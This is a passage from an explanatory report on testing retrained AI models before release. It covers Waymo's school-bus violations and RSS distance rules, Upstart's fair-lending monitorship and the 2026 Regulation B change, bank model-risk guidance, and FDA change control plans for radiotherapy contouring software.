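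Waymo described the Atlanta incident as a perception problem of this kind. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports the company's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, so the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. A careful human driver would probably have guessed from the stopped bus and the children that the lights were on. In the fault described in the recall, by contrast, the software may have recognised the bus and its signals, but another goal took priority over waiting.

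### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some engineers write driving rules as formulas and impose them on the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. The planner can be a learned model, because the formulas apply to whatever path it proposes. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

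*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

(or zero, if the result is negative). Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at *a* during its response time *ρ* and then brakes at only *b*, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 26 metres. When the gap is smaller than that, the car behind has to brake, whatever the planner's output.

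A company can retrain the planner without changing the formula. But the guarantee depends on the car measuring distances and speeds correctly. If the software estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away when it is really 20, the check passes and the car does not brake. Retraining the perception model could therefore weaken the guarantee even if the formula stays the same.

RSS is also about avoiding collisions, not obeying every traffic law. A car that crept past a stopped school bus, ready to brake for any child, might satisfy RSS and still break the law in Texas. Waymo made a related point, without mentioning RSS, when it said in the recall filing that its system for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. An engineer could add a formal rule for school buses, but the car would still have to recognise the bus and its signals.

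### The remote worker who answered "No"

When Waymo's software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to a person. On 12 January 2026, doing so led to a violation, which the NTSB describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

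The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth human driver had gone past, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the human driver behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

The car had obeyed the rule until it received the worker's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the worker gave that answer. The video may have been unclear, or the worker may have misread the scene.

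Further training of the driving software would not have corrected the worker's answer, although it might have made the question unnecessary. A release gate that tested only the software would have missed the problem. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December what criteria the cars and the remote staff use to decide whether to proceed past a stopped bus, and how the company changes the remote staff's interface (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

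### Better than human drivers, or no violations at all

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the November update had improved its cars' performance around school buses beyond that of human drivers, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. This claim is about the share of illegal passes across all encounters. The district counted each pass as a violation and wanted the cars off the road at school times until Waymo could guarantee they would obey the law.

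Waymo's standard has some merit. Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses just over 7,000 times a year, and five of them did so in the incident on 12 January. If a robotaxi illegally passes buses less often than the drivers it replaces, taking it off the road at school times might put children in more danger. However, Waymo did not give the rates behind its claim when it announced the recall.

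The district can reply that being good on average does not legally excuse any driver's occasional violations. Citations also seem to deter human drivers from repeat violations. Koopman quotes Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, as saying that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so an error can recur anywhere in the fleet until the company corrects it.

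Koopman also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, while he estimates around one per 100 for human drivers. But NHTSA's figures from October 2025 imply that each Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as much as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage would cut the difference from twelvefold to roughly threefold. Most of the 24 violations also came before the update was complete, so the comparison doesn't test Waymo's claim about the updated cars. A proper test would need to count how many stopped school buses each group encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in December.

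The district is plainly right that passing a stopped school bus deserves a citation, and it cites human drivers on the same basis. Whether Waymo should have suspended its service while it looked for a remedy is harder to settle. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to that question, but Waymo would have had to show its figures.

The district's request had one clear technical advantage, because it would have replaced a rule that depends on perception with one that depends only on a clock, which a software update is unlikely to weaken. But Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service every school day. Cummings told The Verge that a pause would take only an hour and a half a day, but the district had asked for much more.

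Koopman suggests narrower rules, such as avoiding bus stops around their scheduled times, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. Under the second rule, the software would not have to interpret the lights correctly, but it would still have to recognise the bus, and cars would sometimes wait behind a bus unnecessarily.

### How many buses it takes to show that a fault is gone

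Suppose a car fails to stop in a share *p* of its encounters with school buses, and each encounter is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The formula is known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 encounters without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

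The four hours of tests in Austin could not have shown that the fault was gone. Even if each of the two cars had met a bus every two minutes, there would have been only 240 encounters, and if the cars had stopped correctly every time, a failure rate of 1.2% would still have been possible. Waymo described the tests as a way to collect data on light patterns and conditions, so they may have had a different purpose.

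The only public figure for school bus encounters on the road seems to be Waymo's statement, reported by Blad, that its cars handle thousands a week. The table is based on an assumed 3,000 a week.

| Encounters without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Violations per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 30 |
| 3,000 (one week) | 0.1% | 3 |
| 36,000 (12 weeks) | 0.008% | 0.25 |

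A violation rate that sounds very low can still mean several violations a week in a large fleet. After a run of weeks without a violation, the upper bound on the weekly rate is three divided by the number of those weeks, however many buses the cars meet. A company therefore needs three months without a violation to show that its fleet commits fewer than one a month, and it has to be sure that it would have detected any that occurred.

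The Austin school district recorded five violations between the end of the update and mid-January, a period with about six weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, it would have recorded about nine. Chance alone would produce a drop that large more than one time in ten, so these figures are only slight evidence that the update helped.

Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is much stronger evidence, if it is complete. It covers about 20 weeks of school up to early November 2026, excluding the summer holidays. By the rule of three, the rate of citations would be below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's rate in autumn 2025. The lack of citations is compatible with NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update, because those incidents may have happened before March or may not have led to citations.

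These calculations assume that the failure rate stayed the same, which is doubtful if Waymo kept updating its software. Koopman raises the same objection to the company's record of more than 100 million miles, most of which its cars drove on earlier versions. A company that restarts the count with every release may never record enough encounters before the next one. If it carries the old count over, it assumes that the new release has not changed how the cars behave around buses, but on Waymo's own account the August release did change this behaviour.

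Developers can partly avoid this problem by replaying recorded encounters with school buses through the new software before release. A fleet that meets thousands of buses a week soon has a large collection. But the recordings contain only situations the cars have already met, and the other vehicles in them cannot react when the new software makes the car behave differently than it did in the recording.

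## Upstart's lending model and the test for unequal approval rates

A lender can test a retrained credit model by running past applications through it. A single application is enough to test some rules, such as a ban on using the applicant's sex, but comparing approval rates between groups takes thousands of applications.

From 2020 to 2024, an outside monitor made that comparison for Upstart, an American company whose software assesses and prices personal loans for banks. The monitor found a model that would have narrowed the gap in approval rates, but the monitor and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up to use such a model. In 2026 the federal regulator removed the rule that much of the dispute depended on.

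### Rules about what a credit model may use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. With few exceptions, a credit model may not use these characteristics as inputs. It also may not use a close proxy, which Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes as a variable that predicts well solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic.

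A lender can find barred variables by reading the list of inputs, but needs statistics to find proxies for them. In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor first tried to predict borrowers' age and sex from Upstart's variables. The F1 score for predicting sex was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for guessing from the proportions of men and women. The score for predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older was 0.56, compared with 0.06 for guessing. Many credit variables measure lengths of time, so they would be expected to reveal age.

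The monitor then trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the variables that best predicted age. A variable that improves predictions only because it indicates age should not improve them within either group. These variables still improved predictions slightly, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not mere proxies for age. However, the test can miss some proxies, because a machine-learning model can combine several variables that are not proxies on their own into something that works as one.

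Many lenders also use monotonic constraints, which fix the direction in which an input may move the score. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if nothing else changes. Without the constraint, a few chance defaults in the training data could lead the model to score people earning $62,000 below people earning $58,000.

Credit models often consist of hundreds of small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. To build a tree, the training program splits the borrowers into two groups, for example at an income of $60,000, and gives each group a value. It tries many splits and keeps the one that most reduces the prediction error. Under the constraint, a program such as XGBoost rejects any split on income that would give the higher-income group the lower value, however much it would reduce the error.

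Later splits could still undo this, so the program also limits the values further down the tree. If the two sides get values of 4 and 10, no later value on the lower-income side may exceed the midpoint, 7, and none on the higher-income side may fall below it. The output of each tree therefore never falls as income rises, and neither does the total. This holds after every retraining, as long as the developer leaves the constraint on.

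None of these rules determines the ratio between two groups' approval rates. Suppose income and length of credit history predict repayment about equally well, and a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| High income, long history | 400 | 300 |
| High income, short history | 200 | 240 |
| Low income, long history | 240 | 200 |
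| Low income, short history | 160 | 260 |

The old model approves everyone with a high income, which gives 600 approvals in one group and 540 in the other, an adverse impact ratio of 0.90. The retrained model relies on credit history instead and approves 640 and 500, so the ratio falls to 0.78. Both models approve 1,140 people in total, and neither uses a barred variable or penalises a higher income or a longer credit history. Both would also pass a proxy check, because each variable predicts repayment within each group.

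### How Upstart came to have a monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report on lenders that use data about applicants' education. It concluded that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with a machine-learning company, Sentrana, and a statistician from the consultancy BLDS.

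Upstart changed its model before testing began. It started grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested only the changed model, so the results do not show whether these changes helped.

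Upstart's software decides on loan applications in three stages. A machine-learning model first predicts the chance that the borrower will default or repay early. A pricing program then turns the prediction into an interest rate. Finally, the software offers the loan if the rate is below the lending bank's maximum, and otherwise refuses it.

The same predictions can produce different approval ratios at banks with different maximum rates. A bank with a low maximum refuses more people, so a difference between groups tends to show up in its approvals. A bank with a high maximum approves more of those people but charges them more, so the difference shows up in what they pay. The monitor used one large partner bank with the most permissive maximum rate, and warned that results for other banks might differ.

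Applicants for personal loans don't usually state their race, so the monitor used estimates based on surname and address. If someone had an estimated 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white, the analysis counted that person as half a case in each group.

### When a gap is large enough to act on

For approvals, the monitor treated an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter. For interest rates, it used a threshold of 0.30 for the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. For example, average rates of 22% and 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points would give 0.40, which is over the threshold. In both cases, the gap also had to be statistically significant.

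American employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb of 0.80. The monitor preferred 0.90 because a lender can adjust an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely, whereas the effect of changing a hiring test is much harder to predict. A model with a ratio of 0.86 would need further investigation under the monitor's standard but not under the employment standard.

A threshold also keeps trivial losses from blocking large gains. The monitor gives the example of a new model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The lender would have to reject this model if every decline counted, but can accept it with a threshold of 0.90.

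In data from early 2021, women and Black applicants both had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. It was below 0.90 again in the third quarter of 2021 and, according to Upstart's figures, in the first quarter of 2022. Differences in interest rates stayed under the threshold for every group. The public reports omit many of the exact results as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how far below 0.90 the ratio was.

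Other results changed over the same period. Hispanic applicants had a favourable ratio in early 2021, but Upstart reported an unfavourable one, still above 0.90, by early 2022. The gap between Black and white applicants' risk scores rose from below the 0.30 threshold in the first quarter of 2021 to above it in the third. Changes in the model, the applicants or the method of calculation could each explain these shifts, and the reports do not separate their effects.

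A ratio below 0.90 did not by itself mean Upstart had broken the law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. It becomes unlawful if another practice would meet that need reasonably well while disadvantaging the group less. The monitor therefore had to look for a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model.

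### The search for a less discriminatory model

The monitor's software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and training settings. It retrained the model each time and recalculated its accuracy and the gaps between groups. The software used data on race to choose among models, but none of the models used race to assess an applicant.

A fairer model also had to avoid pushing another group's ratio below 0.90, significantly worsening a ratio already below 0.90, or becoming noticeably less accurate for another group. Most candidates failed because they were too inaccurate or did not improve the ratios.

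The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both defaults and early repayments. A lower score is better. Upstart calculates the score by cross-validation. It divides past borrowers into equal groups called folds, trains the model on all but one fold and tests it on the one left out. It repeats this until each fold has been used once for testing, then averages the results.

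### Two ways to compare the same two models

Upstart already required a candidate model to outperform the current one before release. It retrained the current model on the same recent data as the candidate, so that newer data alone could not make the candidate look better. It then tested both models on the same folds and calculated at least 15 paired differences in error. The candidate passed if its average error was lower by more than chance would explain. Upstart typically also wanted an improvement of at least one point to make the update worthwhile.

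The monitor proposed a different standard for less discriminatory models. It used the variation in the current model's error across five folds to calculate the standard error of the average, which was 10 points. If the test were repeated on new data, the average should fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor would accept a less discriminatory model if its average error was no more than 10 points worse than the current model's.

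The two methods can give opposite answers on the same data. Suppose the two models have these errors:

| Fold | Current model | Fairer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 985 | 991 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,015 | 1,019 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The fairer model is worse on every fold by nearly the same amount, so a paired test leaves almost no doubt that it is less accurate. But the current model's error ranges from 970 to 1,030 across folds, and its average has a standard error of about 11 points, so a loss of 5 points is acceptable by the monitor's standard.

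Upstart's method is better at showing whether one model is less accurate than the other. Some folds contain borrowers who are hard to predict, and pairing removes this variation because both models are tested on the same borrowers. The monitor replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter. In the monitor's view, a company that releases a model knowing that its error may turn out 10 points higher than expected has already accepted performance at that level.

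That argument has a weakness, because the monitor's interval works as a non-inferiority margin, but its width depends on how much data the test uses, which has little to do with how large a loss the business can bear. With 15 folds instead of five, the monitor calculated an interval of only about 5 points, though it thought this was probably too narrow because the folds were not independent. A lender would therefore have to tolerate more inaccuracy for the sake of fairness if it had less data or a more erratic model.

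Some lenders avoid this problem by fixing a margin in advance. The monitor describes institutions that accept a fairer model as long as a standard measure of accuracy falls by no more than 5%, sometimes because they already tolerate a fall of that size before rebuilding a model. A similar argument could apply to Upstart's minimum gain of one point. If the company considers an improvement of half a point too small to justify an update, it would struggle to argue that a loss of half a point is unacceptable. But this argument would justify a margin of only about one point.

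### Model 2 and Model 4

The monitor concentrated on two of the models it found. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Within the monitor's 10-point limit | Yes | No |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
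| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It would not have recommended Model 4, but that model's loss of accuracy was within the wider 20-point range, so the monitor did not rule it out.

Upstart earns a fee for each loan that a borrower accepts, so both models would have increased its immediate income. The banks and investors who fund the loans would have borne the losses, and Upstart feared they would invest elsewhere. Relman Colfax acknowledges that a court might regard the lower profits as evidence that the alternatives did not meet Upstart's needs.

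The profit figures assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right. Any other model therefore counts as wrong wherever it disagrees with the current one, so the figures probably overstate the loss. In a check on past borrowers, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. The figures also exclude people whom Upstart refused but who would have repaid, because nobody knows who they are.

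The monitor also asked whether the fairer models would harm borrowers by approving them for loans they could not repay. When it considered only defaults, not early repayments, Model 2 was essentially as accurate as the current model. Model 4 identified fewer of the borrowers who later defaulted, but it was less likely to mislabel those who repaid. The monitor did not check whether Model 2 would have become less accurate for some groups than for others, although this was one of its own conditions.

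### A gap that nearly disappeared

Cross-validation tests a model on borrowers from the same period as the training data, but a lender applies its model to later applicants, whose circumstances may differ. The monitor therefore ran a separate experiment to see whether a small difference in accuracy would persist.

The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On the same borrowers, it also trained an alternative that had smaller disparities for Black borrowers. On loans from the same period that neither model had seen, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the first model's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and when the monitor divided the data into five parts, the alternative did better on two of them.

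If that result is typical, a lender could lose very little by choosing the fairer model. The monitor itself interpreted it with caution:

- The experiment used a single XGBoost model, not Upstart's full system.
- The monitor chose which variables to remove using data up to early 2021, so the alternative had indirectly benefited from information about the later loans.
- All the loans had passed Upstart's earlier screening, so the test says nothing about how either model would have done on people who were refused.

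The monitor could not tell whether the second problem changed the result, or in which direction. One quarter of later data is also a small basis for a general claim. The experiment makes it plausible that a difference of several points can fade, but it does not show that Model 2's 4.8-point difference would have faded.

### Why the monitor and Upstart could not agree

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished the analysis, which is the problem Ajarra and Basu warn about when they say a model may be gone by the time the auditors report. Recommending Model 2 as a substitute was now pointless, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current model and to every later update.

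Upstart accepted most of the monitor's recommendations. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company improved the tests it runs before every model update and searches for a fairer model whenever a group's ratio is significantly below 0.90. It also adopted the monitor's approach to proxies. However, because of the cost, it planned to use a newer and supposedly more effective technique for reducing disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor wanted Upstart to use it whenever the ratio fell below 0.90.

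Upstart refused to accept the 10-point interval or any similar allowance for lower accuracy. It argued that the method was statistically unsound and that, while a bank might tolerate a slightly worse model, Upstart depends on outside lenders and investors who closely watch how accurately it predicts risk. It also said that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify.

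The monitor replied that a fairer model would rarely, if ever, meet a requirement of equal accuracy. Developers train the current model specifically to minimise the chosen measure of error, so a model trained for another goal as well will usually have a slightly higher error. A company could then run an elaborate search before every release and never adopt any model it found. The final report warns that such testing could become "window-dressing".

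Both sides accepted that a court might disagree with the monitor. Neither courts nor regulators had said how much accuracy a lender must give up, and the official commentary on the law required only that an alternative meet the business need "reasonably" as well. That wording seems to allow some loss, so Upstart's insistence on equal accuracy looks too strict. But the monitor's standard error was a poor way to decide how much loss to allow. A limit on lost profit, set before the search began, would have addressed the disagreement more directly, although the parties would still have had to agree on a number.

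Upstart also proposed a programme that would offer disadvantaged applicants lower interest rates based on where they lived. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to work on or endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024.

### The federal rule that changed in July 2026

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because of its results even if the lender did not mean to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the test in a rule that was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

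The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. It still prohibits lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of" favouring or disadvantaging people based on that characteristic.

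A lender that retrains its model must therefore still follow the rules on barred variables and deliberate proxies, but Regulation B no longer directly considers the approval ratio. The model in the earlier example, whose ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.78 when it switched from income to credit history, would comply as long as nobody had intended the result, and the lender would not have to look for an alternative. A large gap in approval rates might still help to prove intent, but would not be enough on its own.

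The CFPB argues that the effects test has no basis in ECOA's wording. Its opponents reply that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court had already read the same words in employment law to cover unequal effects. They also point out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

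Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. One of the plaintiffs is BLDS, which had worked on the Upstart monitorship, and Public Citizen's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* lists Relman Colfax among the lawyers. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), BLDS and another consultancy say they have lost work because lenders now want less fair-lending analysis. Both consultancies have an interest in the outcome, but if they are right, some lenders have already reduced their testing.

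According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. The case will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to the blog, and the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

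### Where the approval ratio still matters

The Fair Housing Act still prohibits unjustified unequal effects in mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015, and the CFPB cannot change it by amending Regulation B. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such effects, but NCLC argues that people could still sue under the Act itself. The Act does not cover most car loans, credit cards and personal loans.

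State law may cover those loans. Every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, although not all of these statutes clearly cover unintentional effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule, but that rule also faces a challenge.

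A lender that operates nationally may use one retrained model in states with different requirements. It could apply the strictest state's standard everywhere, or calculate the ratio separately for each state that requires it. A lender that checks only a national ratio of 0.92 could miss a ratio of 0.80 in New York.

Calculating the ratio separately for each state requires enough applicants in each one. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from each group in one state and approves 120 from the comparison group and 108 from the protected group. The ratio of approval rates is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 1.07. A gate that blocked only statistically significant differences would pass this model, along with many models that have a real problem. The lender could combine several months of decisions, but if it retrains every month, the total will mix decisions from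 different versions of the model.

### What bank supervisors expect when a model changes

Banks also have to show their supervisors that their models are reliable. From 2011 until April 2026, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that advised banks to validate a model before using it, monitor its performance afterwards and validate it again after a material change. The Federal Reserve then replaced it with SR 26-2.

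The new guidance is not binding, so a bank does not break a rule just by departing from it. Such guidance typically covers statistical models that predict default, like Upstart's. The new guidance excludes generative AI, such as a chatbot that explains mortgages, and purely rule-based processes, such as a program that blocks loans above a fixed limit. A bank that combines all three in one lending service would need to find standards for the chatbot and the program elsewhere. Regulators have promised a request for information, which would let banks and others comment.

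Guidance of this kind is also a weak substitute for the effects test. SR 11-7 defined model risk by the harm that follows when a bank relies on wrong or misused model outputs. A bank can show that a retrained model predicts defaults as well as the old one without calculating an approval ratio. The models in the income and credit-history example could both pass an accuracy check.

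## Medical devices whose retraining the FDA approves in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve in advance the tests a retrained model must pass, whereas the new American banking guidance largely leaves the choice of tests to the bank. A manufacturer describes its planned changes to the model and the tests the new version must pass, and the FDA reviews this description along with the device. If a later version passes those tests, the manufacturer can release it without another review.

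The FDA calls this description a predetermined change control plan. It is effectively a release gate that the FDA approves before the new model exists. Even if the gate works well for a single update, the model may still get gradually worse over ten updates.

### Why a manufacturer might never retrain

Most medical software reaches the American market through the 510(k) procedure. The FDA clears a device once the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device without a predicate.

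After the FDA clears a device, any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Retraining can easily have such an effect, so a manufacturer that retrained every quarter might have to prepare four submissions a year. It could avoid this work by never retraining, but then its model would go out of date.

The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. It covers all three routes to market, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers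 can still submit each change separately.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. A manufacturer might plan to retrain on more scans of the same kind, or to accept images from another company's scanner. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also says how often the software will be updated and whether every hospital will get the same version. If the software will update itself without human review, the FDA suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails" on how far it may change.

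The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers the data for training and testing. The test data should represent the intended patients and be independent of the training data, and should generally come from different sites.
- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what prompts the manufacturer to retrain.
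- Performance evaluation covers the tests, the statistical methods and the acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer has to fix in advance.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them, and how it monitors performance in real use.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. FDA officials said in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the assessment should help show that the modified device will remain as safe and effective as the unchanged version.

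A plan cannot change what a device is for, such as by turning software that outlines healthy organs into software that finds tumours. The FDA also considers most changes to the indications for use, such as the condition a device treats, too hard to assess in advance. It may accept narrow exceptions, such as use with an additional component.

A manufacturer generally can't revise the plan itself without a new submission. Otherwise, it could respond to a failed test by relaxing the criteria.

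### What happens when a retrained model fails

A manufacturer whose retrained model misses the criteria can keep selling the old version without breaching the plan. It can also ask the FDA to review the new model separately. If it releases the new model without that review, it is probably breaking the law. The FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and could ask a court to stop sales or seize the product.

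The manufacturer may also adjust the model and test it again. This is often reasonable, but each retest gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck.

These rules cover failures that the manufacturer finds before release. If a fault appears only after release, the manufacturer needs a way to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Software that outlines organs for radiotherapy

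Contour ProtégéAI+ outlines organs on CT and MR scans so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy. A trained professional reviews each outline and, if necessary, corrects it. GE HealthCare, which owns the manufacturer, MIM Software, expects to update the model under the plan in future, according to AuntMinnie's *GEHC nets FDA clearance for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0*. The tests appear in the summary that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter of 27 March.

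For the clearance itself, MIM tested two new models, one for the brain and one for the male pelvis, on 189 scans from seven institutions. It compared them with an older MIM product that adapts outlines from a library of example scans. One measure was the Dice score, which compares the software's outline *A* with an expert's outline *B*:

Dice = 2 × (overlap of *A* and *B*) / (size of *A* + size of *B*).

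A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. MIM also measured the average distance between the outlines and asked users to rate the results from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 means an outline needs minor edits but still saves time.

The Dice score could be at most 0.1 lower than the older product's, and the average distance at most 2 mm greater. Both limits applied to the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for the difference. An organ or other structure had to pass only two of the three tests to be included in the released model.

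For example, the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, met the criteria under this rule even though users thought its outlines needed a good deal of editing. They rated the outlines 2.6 on average, below the required 3. However, the Dice score rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the average distance fell from 1.18 to 0.85 mm. The data were still compatible with a fall of 0.09 in the Dice score, which was just inside the margin.

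### How MIM may retrain the software

The plan covers five kinds of change. Three add models or apply existing ones to another type of scan. The other two are retraining on better data and retraining with a model design that the FDA has already cleared. A retrained structure must again pass at least two of three tests:

| Test | Fixed limit | Comparison with the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Below 3 mm | Non-inferior |
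| Dice score | Above a threshold based on published results for that structure | Non-inferior |
| User rating | Average of 3 or higher | None |

Each retrained model is compared with the most recently released model, not the one that the FDA reviewed. The summary gives no margin for these comparisons. If MIM kept the margin of 0.1, two retrainings could in principle lower the Dice score for the brainstem from 0.90 to 0.70 without failing either comparison.

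The fixed limits offer some protection against this, but the brainstem's average distance was only 0.78 mm at clearance, so it could almost quadruple before reaching the 3 mm limit. A structure could also fail the Dice test completely and still pass on distance and user ratings. However, MIM must also check the total length of outline that clinicians would have to redraw, and compare the results with clinical guidelines.

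Clinicians who review outlines one at a time catch bad ones, but they are less likely to spot a gradual decline in average quality across many outlines. A clinician who spends slightly longer on corrections than last year may not notice the change, or may blame the scans.

MIM must also check groups such as age ranges and scanner types. The results must show either clinical non-inferiority or "statistical homogeneity", which presumably means no significant difference between groups. As with the lender's ratios for single states, a small group can meet the second condition because it has too little data to reveal a difference. In the clearance tests, only about 13 of the 189 patients were known to be between 20 and 40 years old. MIM advises that outlines for patients under 40 may need closer review.

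When an update is ready, MIM will tell its customers and send them release notes so they can decide whether to install it. A faulty update may therefore not reach every hospital at once. The published plan describes no procedure for withdrawing an update after release.

### What a plan costs and how much the public learns

The FDA reviewed the previous version, which had no plan, in 27 days in early 2025, according to the agency's record. The version with the plan took 179 days, according to 510k Database's *K253270 Contour ProtégéAI+*. The later submission also introduced a new model design and went through a fuller type of review, which may explain some of the difference. Reviewing a plan still takes time, so a plan is probably worth the effort only if the manufacturer expects several updates.

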